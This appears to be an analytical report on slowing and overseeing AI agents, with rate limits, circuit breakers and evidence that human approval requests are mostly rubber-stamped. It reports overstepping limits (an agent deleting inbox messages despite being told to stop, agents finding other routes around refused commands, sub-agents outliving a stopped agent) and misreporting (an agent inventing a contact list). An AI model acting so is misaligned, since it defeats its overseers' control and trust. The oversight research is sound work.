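Prices are now lowest from about 7 a.m. to noon and highest from noon to 4 p.m. Jung and colleagues describe morning margins as lower, but their hourly estimates are relative to midnight. If the midnight increase was close to the daily average of 6 cents, margins at 7 a.m. were still about a cent higher than before the rule. That agrees with Denter's calculation that the average petrol price rose at every hour of the day.

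| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price changes a day | More than 20 | Six to eight |
| Price peaks a day | Seven or eight | One, at noon |
| Cheapest time to buy | Several short periods, hard to predict | Late morning |
| Petrol margin | Fairly steady | About 6 cents a litre higher in the first two weeks |

The government's first evaluation, reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, found that prices had become steadier during the day but probably not lower. By September the gap between the day's highest and lowest diesel prices was 17 cents a litre, wider than before the rule, according to the motoring association ADAC in onvista's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026). The price-comparison site benzinpreis.de had forecast a much wider gap of 28 cents in *Neue 12-Uhr-Spritpreis-Regel dreht Preisbenachteiligung um* (2026).

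The wide gap makes the time of purchase matter more. Someone who can buy at 11 a.m. may pay less than before, while a commuter driving home or a family on a long journey may pay more. Similarly, benzinpreis.de had forecast that business customers would gain at the expense of commuters and private drivers. Justus Haucap, an economist who worked on both the laboratory study and the German one, says some stations have also shortened their opening hours because night-time sales are now less profitable.

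Enforcement has been patchy. insider.gr's *Γερμανία* reports that a consumer service found 2,995 of 15,240 stations had raised prices outside the permitted hour, about 17,000 times in total. The count excluded changes between 11:30 and 12:30. Station operators blamed slow connections and outdated equipment. Fines can reach €100,000, but Cedar News' *Verstöße gegen Tankregel* (2026) reported in November that Hesse had so far imposed only small ones. The Cartel Office now detects violations automatically and passes them to the states.

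By September ADAC, the independent stations and several state governments wanted the rule abolished. Sonntagsblatt's *Aiwanger* quoted Bavaria's economy minister as saying the experiment had failed. The independents' opposition is surprising, since their margins had risen most in April. They may have lost customers since then, or the gain may not have lasted.

Later data will be harder to interpret because the government cut fuel tax in May and June and again in October, and low water on the Rhine disrupted supplies in the west. Average petrol prices rose by 18.2 cents a litre between the second and third quarters while crude oil became cheaper, according to the Cartel Office's *Quartalsbericht der Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe veröffentlicht* (2026). The noon rule was in force in both quarters, so it cannot easily explain that rise.

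The government also plans a maximum price for fuel. The Cartel Office's president, Andreas Mundt, warned that if the maximum is too high, companies may all move their prices towards it instead of undercutting one another. A fixed hour for price rises carries a similar risk, as Perth's Thursday price rises showed.

Germany could change the rule without abandoning it. Haucap proposed to parliament that price apps should show only the cheapest stations, so that stations would have to compete for a place on the list. Siemroth (2026) modelled which hour for the daily rise would keep average prices lowest in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*. Limiting cuts as well as rises would slow retaliation, but drivers would lose the cuts that German stations still make through the afternoon.

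The law requires an evaluation after one year. Jung and colleagues measured the prices stations posted but not how many litres they sold at each price, so the evaluation will need hourly sales figures to show whether drivers paid more overall.

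## How would delays for AI agents work?

Germany's noon rule limits one kind of action in one trade. An AI agent can negotiate, place orders, send messages and start other agents, and it may deal with agents from companies its owner doesn't know. Proposals for slowing agents therefore apply to whole classes of action. Most of these proposals are still brief and don't specify how long a delay should last or who would be exempt.

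### Holding an action and holding a deal

Reid and colleagues propose two kinds of delay for markets where agents from several companies trade. A mandatory transaction delay comes between an agent's decision and the resulting action, for example between choosing a supplier and sending the order. It gives other sellers, regulators and other agents time to respond. A clearance period starts once two agents agree on a deal, and lets the people they act for intervene before the deal becomes final.

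In one example, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace, where each supplier has its own sales agent. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the person in charge realises she meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The company can then do little except use the marketplace's dispute process.

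A transaction delay would not have helped much. If the marketplace had held the order for an hour, the agent would have sent the same order an hour later. A one-day clearance period would have worked if somebody at the company had looked at the deal during it. To make the review easier, Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents set out the terms in a fixed format before they commit, so that the reviewer can read one summary instead of several days of messages.

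The simplest remedy, which requires no waiting, is for the agent's software to read the current limit when it commits. That would have caught this error because she had already corrected the limit. If she had never noticed her mistake, only the clearance period would have given her another chance to fix it.

A clearance period also costs the seller money. If a buyer has a day to cancel a $15,000 server order and the price falls overnight, the buyer's agent can cancel and reorder at the lower price, but the seller gains nothing if the price rises. The right to cancel is worth roughly 0.4 times the typical price movement over the period. If server prices moved as much as the share price in earlier examples, about 1.26% in a day, that would be about $75 per deal, and sellers would add it to their prices. People rarely bother to cancel for such small gains, but an agent could do it every time.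 A marketplace could allow cancellation only when an agent exceeded its authority, but somebody would then have to judge each claim.

### Caps, charges and breakers

Delays do not reduce the number of things an agent does, so Reid and colleagues also propose rate limits. A company can cap how many sub-agents (agents that another agent starts) run at once, how often they call outside services and how many resources they use. One reason is that sub-agents may keep running after somebody stops the agent that started them. If 50 of them remain and each may make ten calls an hour, they can make up to 500 calls an hour until somebody notices. If each also shuts down automatically after two hours, they can make at most 1,000 calls in total.

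A limit can also depend on how busy the supervisors are. Suppose two reviewers can together check 40 cases an hour and the agents submit 50. After eight hours, 80 cases are waiting. Reid and colleagues suggest that the system should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers when the workload passes a set level.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for a "sandbox" economy, a market in which agents trade services with one another behind controlled connections to the outside world. Software would monitor the market for warning signs such as a sudden rise in trading between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or new tools appearing unusually fast.

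The response would escalate in steps, from raising transaction costs or limiting the call rate for particular fast agents or one part of the market, to pausing all non-essential activity. Stock exchanges usually halt trading for everyone or no one. A milder first step is appealing because it can slow a runaway program without slowing the others.

The rule for restarting is weaker. Activity would resume once overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Regulators took months to explain the flash crash of May 2010, and no market could stay shut that long. The breaker would need a default for problems nobody can explain quickly, such as restarting at a tenth of the normal speed.

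Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on Tobin's currency tax. At a penny a message, an agent that exchanges 20 messages to sell a £200 bicycle pays 20 pence, while one that asks for a price every second pays £864 a day. The tax would discourage agents from flooding others with requests or wearing them down with repeated offers. It would do little to stop an agent that expects to make thousands of pounds from a single message.

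They acknowledge that customers may choose a careless agent over a careful one, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. They propose a safety certificate that buyers would pay extra for, but concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

### Does a delay calm a market?

Reid and colleagues expect mandatory transaction delays to slow feedback loops and damp them, making the swings smaller. They cite *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in support. But a delay can slow a loop without damping it.

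One of their examples shows the difference. A few companies sell much the same product, such as electricity, and thousands of agents shop for their owners. When one company cuts its price, the agents rush to it. The company responds to the demand by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest company, which then raises its price too.

Let *x*(*t*) be the number of customers one company has above its usual number in hour *t*. Extra customers push its price up, so agents leave, and they return when it has too few. Each hour the agents move a fraction *k* of the surplus, but a delay of *d* hours means that they are acting on the surplus as it was *d* hours ago:

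*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

Suppose *k* is 0.8 and a company that has had its usual number of customers suddenly gains 100 more.

| Hour | No delay | One-hour delay | Two-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | −60 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | −76 | −60 |
| 5 | 0 | −28 | −140 |
| 6 | 0 | 33 | −156 |
| 10 | 0 | −38 | 215 |
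| 15 | 0 | 2 | −320 |

Without a delay, the surplus disappears within a few hours. With a one-hour delay, the number of customers overshoots in both directions but gradually settles. With a two-hour delay, agents order 80 departures in each of the first three hours, because none of the earlier departures has gone through yet. As a result, 240 customers leave to remove a surplus of 100, and the company ends up 140 short. The agents then overcorrect in the other direction, and each swing is larger than the last until the company has no customers left.

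The swings stay the same size when *k* is at the limit between settling and growing. Substituting a wave of constant size into the equation gives this limit as 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)). It is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one hour, about 0.618 with two hours and about 0.15 with ten. The longer the delay, the more gently agents have to react for the market to settle.

A delay does help when feedback is self-reinforcing, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal frightens other customers into withdrawing. If the minus sign in the equation becomes a plus, the problem grows by 80% an hour without a delay and eventually by about 40% an hour with a delay of two hours. It then takes nearly seven hours instead of four to grow tenfold. This gives the bank about three more hours to respond, but the delay alone does not stop the run.

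The problem in the electricity market comes from acting on old information, and a different kind of delay avoids it. If agents may switch only every third hour but use the current numbers when they do, the surplus falls from 100 to 20 after three hours and to 4 after six, with no overshoot. A platform that holds an agent's order should therefore make the agent confirm it at the end of the wait, using the latest price and the agent's latest spending limit. Frequent batch auctions already let traders change their orders until the interval ends.

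### Weaker and less synchronised reactions

The reaction strength *k* depends on how many agents respond and how strongly. A platform can lower it by letting only a random half of the agents switch in any hour, which cuts *k* from 0.8 to 0.4. That is below the limit of 0.618, so the market settles even with a two-hour delay.

Varying the delays can also help. If each switch takes a random time between zero and four hours, the average delay is still two hours, but the agents no longer all correct the same surplus at once. The limit on *k* rises to about 0.95, and the market settles slowly.

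| Rule, with *k* at 0.8 before any change | Largest surplus or shortage in each swing |
|---|---|
| Every switch takes two hours | 100, −156, 215, −320 |
| The same, but a random half of agents may switch each hour | 100, −52, 25, −12 |
| Switches take zero to four hours at random | 100, −72, 61, −51 |

These numbers come from a very simple model. Agents that could predict one another's moves might hold back even without a rule requiring it, and no real market has a constant *k*. Whether the model describes a real danger depends on how strongly AI agents react and how alike they are.

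Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, provide some evidence on the first point. They tested 14 language models in simulated markets for a single share. Most markets had 20 agents, all running the same model. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, a share paid 0.4 or 1.0 units with equal probability, and cash earned 5%. The share was therefore worth 14 units throughout the 20 rounds (the average payment of 0.7 divided by 0.05).

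The agents forecast prices mainly from recent price movements. In some markets they pushed the price well away from 14, and during these bubbles they wrote about chasing a rising price or riding it for a while. All orders in a round went into one auction at a single price, so acting faster gave no agent an advantage. Batching orders this way can stop agents from racing each other, but it does not stop them from all buying for the same bad reason.

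The agents also traded closely in line with their own forecasts. Human investors often don't, partly because they are inattentive or put off decisions, and this weakens their reactions. Replacing people with agents could therefore raise *k* even if the agents' forecasts were no worse than people's.

The bubbles shrank when Ouyang and Sui added instructions that discouraged particular biases, and grew when the instructions encouraged those biases. This is direct evidence that weaker reactions calm an agent market, but it comes from small artificial markets. A regulator who wanted to rely on it would also have to know what instructions each trading firm gives its agents.

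Using different models should make agents less alike, but does not guarantee this. Reid and colleagues describe four agents organising an event in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents from several companies work together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. The agents took the file as proof and searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it did not exist.

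### Experiments with agent markets

In a preregistered experiment, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026, *The Market Is the Reward*) compared continuous trading with periodic batches at a single price. They used a simulated market where traders bet on the release of datasets. Some traders used strong agents, some used weak ones, and others were slow.

In 40 simulated worlds with simple programmed agents, batching turned the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 9.2. Without slow traders, batching made no difference to the result. In six worlds where Anthropic's Claude models read the news and judged the odds, batching improved the market's overall score every time but did not protect slow traders, whose figure was −0.83, give or take 0.63.

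One possible reason is that the Claude models' judgements were more moderate. Agents that react less to news take less from slow traders, so there is less for batching to prevent. Six worlds are too few to establish this, but the result is a reason not to assume that a rule designed for fast programs will protect people from AI agents.

The simulation also suggests an alternative to rate limits: changing what an agent is paid for. A program that monitored the news and earned a fee for each report flooded the market with repeats. This led to 2.22 contracts with the wrong outcome per world, compared with 0.80 when the program was paid only for new evidence. Paying only for new evidence removed the incentive to send repeats, whereas a cap would only have reduced their number.

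AI agents have begun trading real goods on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to sell, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. An agent for each person then posted listings and bargained in four parallel chat channels. Two channels used only Anthropic's Opus model, and two used a mix of Opus and the smaller Haiku. The employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI-agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part with $100 each, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

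The time between the agents' agreement and the handover could serve as a clearance period, but the owners may not have known when to object. Chen and colleagues report that the same bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale).

In Project Swap, agents traded books for 201 people. Participants ended with an average score of 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was possible, and 85% of the shortfall came from agents having an imprecise idea of what their owners wanted. A delay would help with that only if the agent used the time to ask its owner about those preferences. Chen and colleagues say the first live marketplaces combine tests of agents with rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals. Project Swap kept its rules fixed, so it cannot show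 what a stricter limit would change.

If shopping agents tend to accept the first reasonable offer, sellers could end up competing to answer first instead of offering a better price. A platform could prevent this by holding all offers for a minute and showing them together in random order, a delay that would hardly matter to a customer buying a sofa. Researchers could test this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft whose buying and selling agents handle everything from search and enquiry to negotiation and payment. They can also use it to look for bias and manipulation.

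The closest experiment for financial markets is *Project Logos*, a simulation of AI portfolio managers that the Bank for International Settlements and its partners launched in June 2026. A poster for the project lists plans to compare the agents with programs that follow fixed rules, find out what makes the agents act alike, examine whether they amplify stress, and test interventions. The project could therefore estimate how strongly agents react and how synchronized their reactions are, which a regulator would need to know before choosing a delay. A simulation can still miss rare failures because, as Inverso and colleagues point out, it only samples the ways a market can behave. They recommend mathematical models that can rule out some failures altogether.

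### Who could impose the rules

Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that belong to one organisation, agents on a shared platform with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet.

| Rule | One company | Shared platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before an action | The company, for all its agents | The operator, for all members | Each company, for its own agents only |
| Clearance period | The company, before it accepts a deal | The operator, for both sides of a deal | Payment networks or the law, for some purchases |
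| Rate limit | The company, per agent and in total | The operator, per member | Each website, for visitors it can identify |
| Circuit breaker | The company, for its own agents | The operator, for the whole market | Nobody, for the whole network |

A company can put the rules into the software that carries out its agents' actions. The model can propose a thousand orders a minute, but the software passes on only as many as the limit allows. The company can do this now without anyone else's permission, but it cannot make a supplier wait or take back a deal that the supplier has already acted on.

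A platform operator can impose a delay on both sides of a trade, because members accept its terms when they join. It can build the delay into the system that transmits orders, so that agents cannot skip it. The operator is also the only party that sees all the trading, and it needs that view to trigger a circuit breaker or notice that thousands of agents are switching at once.

If harmful instructions spread through several tool libraries and marketplaces on the open internet, the operators would have to pause these services together. Reid and colleagues find no organisation that could call such a halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other people's business.

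Rate limits on the open internet also fail if one owner can run many agents. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. A cap of ten actions an hour for each agent would let the average owner's agents take 880 an hour. The cap therefore has to apply to the owner, which requires a reliable way to link agents to people. No widely trusted organisation issues identities that do this.

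Payment networks may be the nearest substitute for a platform operator. Mastercard's Agent Pay service, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer see that an agent made a purchase. A card issuer could therefore hold large purchases by agents for an hour and let the cardholder's own purchases through at once. The hold would cover only agents that identify themselves, and it would not delay an agent that deletes files or publishes confidential documents, because those actions involve no payment.

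## Do people use the time a delay gives them?

A card issuer's one-hour hold on an agent's purchase protects the cardholder only if she looks at the purchase in time, understands what the agent is buying, and can still refuse. If each condition is met half the time, independently of the others, the hold stops one bad purchase in eight. A longer hold gives her more chance to look, but it won't help if she can't tell from the issuer's message what she is approving.

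### Why people stop checking

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the classic account of how people work with automatic systems in their 1997 review, *Humans and Automation*. They used "misuse" to mean relying on a system so much that the operator misses its failures or accepts its bad decisions, and "disuse" to mean neglecting a system, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without properly checking it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, whether from people or software. A clerk with automation bias reads the invoices her colleague prepares but not the ones a program prepares, while a clerk with approval fatigue has stopped reading both by mid-afternoon. Reducing the number of invoices should help with approval fatigue but may do nothing for automation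 bias.

Checking also rarely finds a dangerous request. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes a minute to check, a careful person spends about 17 hours checking safe requests for every dangerous one they find.

### Approving nearly everything

Breeden doubted that a person could realistically check every action an agent takes, and Anthropic's figures support her. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too.

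Anthropic tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop suggests fatigue, unless the later commands were harder to recognise. People may take more care with their own files than the testers did with a practice project. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most requests with an automated check.

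Many users have stopped looking at approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Other users write standing rules that approve some commands automatically, and these rules can be very broad. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic let its Codex agent run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program.

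Experience seems to make people more permissive. The Decoder reports an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. That could be a better use of their attention, as long as they can undo what the agent does before they step in.

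### Understanding the request

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. A user who sees only the file's name wouldn't benefit from more time to decide.

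People also approve questionable actions described in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these seven actions. They spent 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per decision.

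Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32%.

### Refusing

A refusal is useful only if it stops the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Even if software enforces the refusal, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents do this by design, so a user who refuses one command may soon face a different one with the same effect.

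Refusing a request also takes time, so someone with a deadline may approve it just to keep working. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure rather than growing trust. This is a problem for software that learns from past decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, suggests that a program could stop asking about actions the user always approves. If a program learned this way from Anthropic's testers, it would treat most of them as willing to allow dangerous commands.

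### Reviewing twice as much code

Many software teams hold each change to a program until a second person has reviewed it, and AI tools have greatly increased the number of changes waiting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

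| Share of changes that received | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's total number of changes grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved most of the extra ones without commenting. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, while the number that human reviewers commented on rose from 39 to roughly 65.

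The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. The share that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues also treat as roughly flat. Neither figure shows that review still worked. The acceptance rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and they had become more lenient or handed the job to software. Developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a fault, so security holes and code that is hard to maintain can go unreversed. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Another possible explanation for the flat figures is that much of the earlier human review had caught little.

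The decline in review may be due as much to who submits the changes as to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap. A group the paper calls fleet operators had the lowest review rate. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

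Skipping review can also be sensible. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that accept some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes skipped review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. These projects seem to focus review on the changes they consider riskier.

### A trading agent with and without approval

In *AllPath*, Zhang (2026) describes a personal trading agent that uses simulated money at live market prices. Each night it reviews its day and can propose changes to its own trading rules. From 11 to 27 August 2026, each proposal waited for the operator, who is also the paper's first author.

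The operator approved four of the six proposals and vetoed two. Both vetoed proposals had passed every automatic check and would have added purchases near the current price after a rise. The operator refused them because they believed chip shares move in cycles and would become cheaper again. One of the approved proposals corrected an error. A limit on the size of a holding was set at 12 where the program expected a fraction such as 0.2, so it had never had any effect.

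The median decision took 8.8 hours. The fastest took 11 minutes, and the slowest took 80.7 hours, over a weekend. Most of the time was probably spent waiting rather than thinking, because the agent made its proposals at night and the operator usually answered the next morning.

For the next five weeks, the agent's nightly proposals took effect automatically if they passed the checks. All 56 passed and took effect, each within about two minutes. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added this way, a median of eight days after they took effect. Zhang takes this as evidence that human review still happened, only about a week later. A late review may be good enough for slow strategies and simulated money, but an agent that sends real payments could lose a week's worth of payments before anyone objects.

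Zhang warns against treating the two periods as an experiment, because one followed the other and the market had moved in between. Six decisions by one person also can't establish how often a human would veto such changes. A removed rule was not necessarily bad, since the operator may have been reorganising a strategy. The operator was also less sceptical of other proposals, rejecting only one of the 57 that came through chats with the agent in the second period and still needed approval.

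### Asking fewer and larger questions

An agent can ask its user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single step. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, although users may also reject a harmless plan because they want something else.

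Asking fewer questions is not enough. Yan compared three ways of supervising the simulated assistant. Participants either decided on every action, decided only on the doubtful ones that an automated check passed along, or set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Every action | Automated check | Participants' own rules |
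|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate for requests that went too far | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all such actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Participants who wrote rules set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved more. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan did not test this. The comparison is also imperfect, because Yan assigned all the late recruits to the rules group to make up its numbers. Still, the result suggests that people who see fewer requests may not study each one more carefully.

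### Second reviewers and automated checks

Two people who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25% if their mistakes were independent, but in practice their mistakes may overlap. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The human testers caught 15% of the commands the check had blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it had missed. The testers and the check thus tended to miss the same commands, and adding a person raised the total caught by less than one percentage point.

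A second reviewer might do better if told to attack a change. While Zhang was building the trading agent, an independent reviewer was told to attack each change before release, and caught 13 of the 20 problems Zhang later listed. This supports testing software before release, but neither Zhang nor Anthropic measured whether a second approver helps during a delay.

The evidence for automated checks is stronger, though most of it comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reports that its check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Often only the user can say whether they agreed, so a delay is most useful if the software asks them, much as a British bank may phone a customer about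 a held payment. Even when asked, participants in Yan's experiment approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions that the automated check had referred to them. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

### When nobody answers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes two defaults. For medium-risk actions, the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels within, for example, 30 seconds. For high-risk actions, it waits until the user approves. Someone who looks at her phone every ten minutes has a 1 in 20 chance of seeing a medium-risk request in time to cancel it. If she misses a high-risk request, the agent does not act.

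Some systems already refuse by default. Zhang's approval links expire after 24 hours, and a proposed change that fails a check does not take effect. If Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the program hands control to a person, or shuts down if running unattended. None of these designs comes with a test of whether refusal by default prevents more harm than it causes. The case for refusal by default is strongest when an action is hard to undo and waiting does little harm.

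Refusing an action can be dangerous when waiting does damage. Zhang's system never lets its limits on order size stop the operator from closing an option position, because closing it reduces the operator's risk. Refusals can also annoy people enough that they remove the safeguard. OpenAI argues that a team of agents cannot "halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission, and says that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced rules.

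## How long should a delay be?

Each hour that a payment is held does the same harm to an honest customer. It also gives reviewers another chance to find a bad payment, but fewer remain as they find them, so each extra hour prevents less harm than the last. The best delay ends when the next hour would do more harm than it prevents.

### The cost of waiting and the harm avoided

Suppose a bank holds *N* payments for *T* hours, and each hour of waiting costs *c* per payment. If nobody checks anything, fraud will cost *L* on average. Reviewers find bad payments at a rate of *m* per hour, so the share they have still missed after *T* hours is e^(−*mT*). The total cost is:

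*N* · *c* · *T* + *L* · e^(−*mT*)

At any moment, waiting costs *N* · *c* an hour and saves *m* · *L* · e^(−*mT*) an hour. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best delay:

*T* = (1/*m*) · ln(*Lm*/(*Nc*))

In an invented example, a bank handles 100,000 payments, each hour of delay costs 10 pence per payment, and the expected loss without a delay is £1 million. Reviewers find about 39% of the remaining bad payments each hour (*m* = 0.5). The best delay is 2 × ln 50, or about 7.8 hours.

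| Delay | Cost of waiting | Expected loss from fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| 1 hour | £10,000 | £607,000 | £617,000 |
| 4 hours | £40,000 | £135,000 | £175,000 |
| 7.8 hours | £78,000 | £20,000 | £98,000 |
| 12 hours | £120,000 | £2,000 | £122,000 |
| 24 hours | £240,000 | Almost nothing | £240,000 |

After a delay of 7.8 hours, waiting another hour would cost £10,000 but prevent less than £8,000 of fraud. The bank needs only a rough estimate of the possible loss, because a loss ten times as large would lengthen the best delay by just 4.6 hours.

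The detection rate matters more. Poorer checking calls for a longer delay, up to a point. If *m* falls to 0.25, the best delay rises to 12.9 hours and the total cost to £169,000. At 0.05, the best delay is 32 hours and the total cost is £522,000. At 0.01 or below, the bank should not delay payments at all, because even the first hour costs more than it saves.

The formula also assumes that reviewers would eventually catch everything. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. If reviewers could never recognise 86% of the bad payments, the best delay would be 3.9 hours, and it would cut the total cost by only about 8%. The delay also has to be counted in hours when someone is working. If the reviewers go home at 6 p.m., a payment made then leaves the bank at about 1:50 a.m., before anyone has looked at it.

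### Holding only the riskiest payments

A bank can spare honest customers most of the waiting by holding only the payments its software rates as riskiest. If it holds the riskiest 5%, the loss it can prevent depends on how much of the total expected loss comes from those payments.

| Rule | If the riskiest 5% carry 95% of the loss | If they carry 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every payment for 7.8 hours | £98,000 | £98,000 |
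| Hold only the riskiest 5%, for 13 to 14 hours | £58,000 | £208,000 |
| Hold the riskiest 5% as long, and the rest for 1.9 or 4.7 hours | £45,000 | £71,000 |

The held payments cost less than £8,000 in either case, including the fraud that reviewers miss. When the bank holds only the riskiest 5%, nearly all the remaining cost comes from bad payments among the 95% it lets through at once. Checking the held payments twice as fast would save only about £3,500 in the 80% case. With these figures, holding just the riskiest 5% costs less than holding everything only if those payments account for at least 91% of the loss.

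That threshold falls as waiting becomes more expensive. If an hour's wait costs £1 per payment instead of 10 pence, holding every payment costs £522,000, and the riskiest 5% need to account for only about 53% of the loss. Targeting therefore suits services that customers need quickly, even if the software is mediocre, but where waiting costs little, letting the other payments through is justified only if the software is very good.

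In this example, using two delays costs less than either simple rule. It cannot do worse than one delay for everyone if reviewers work equally well under both, because the bank could set the two delays to the same length. The bank should let the lower-risk payments through immediately only if they carry less than about 2% of the loss. With the example's other figures unchanged, India's proposed ₹10,000 threshold would meet this condition, since transfers below it account for 1.5% of the money lost to reported fraud.

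### How often should a market trade?

Economists have asked a similar question about financial markets, where the delay is the time between auctions. *Too Fast or Too Slow?* (Fricke and Gerig, 2015) models a security that trades only in regular auctions. A longer interval lets more investors take part, which makes the price more accurate because the auction in effect averages their different estimates of the security's value. But the true value moves while their orders wait. The best interval balances these two sources of error.

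Twu and Wang give the resulting formula as:

*T* = (2*H*/√3) · σ/(φ√*n*)

Here *n* is the number of investors arriving in a given time, φ is the volatility of the security's value and σ measures how much investors' valuations differ. *H* is smaller when the security follows the rest of the market closely, because traders can then estimate its value from other prices. Quadrupling the number of investors or doubling the volatility would halve the interval.

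*Precision Timing and High-Speed Trading in Financial Markets* (Gerig, 2019), a presentation, puts the best interval for a typical American share at 0.2 to 0.9 seconds. *Are ultra-fast markets harmful?* (Fricke, 2015) gives one to three seconds for the largest American shares, and the published version of the model (Fricke and Gerig, 2018) gives "a few seconds". These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about σ, which nobody can observe directly. Twu and Wang assumed that σ was 1% or 2% and got their one to three seconds for Taiwan by treating it as a daily volatility, like φ. If σ is instead a lasting difference of opinion of that size, which seems closer to the model's meaning, the same formula gives two to six minutes.

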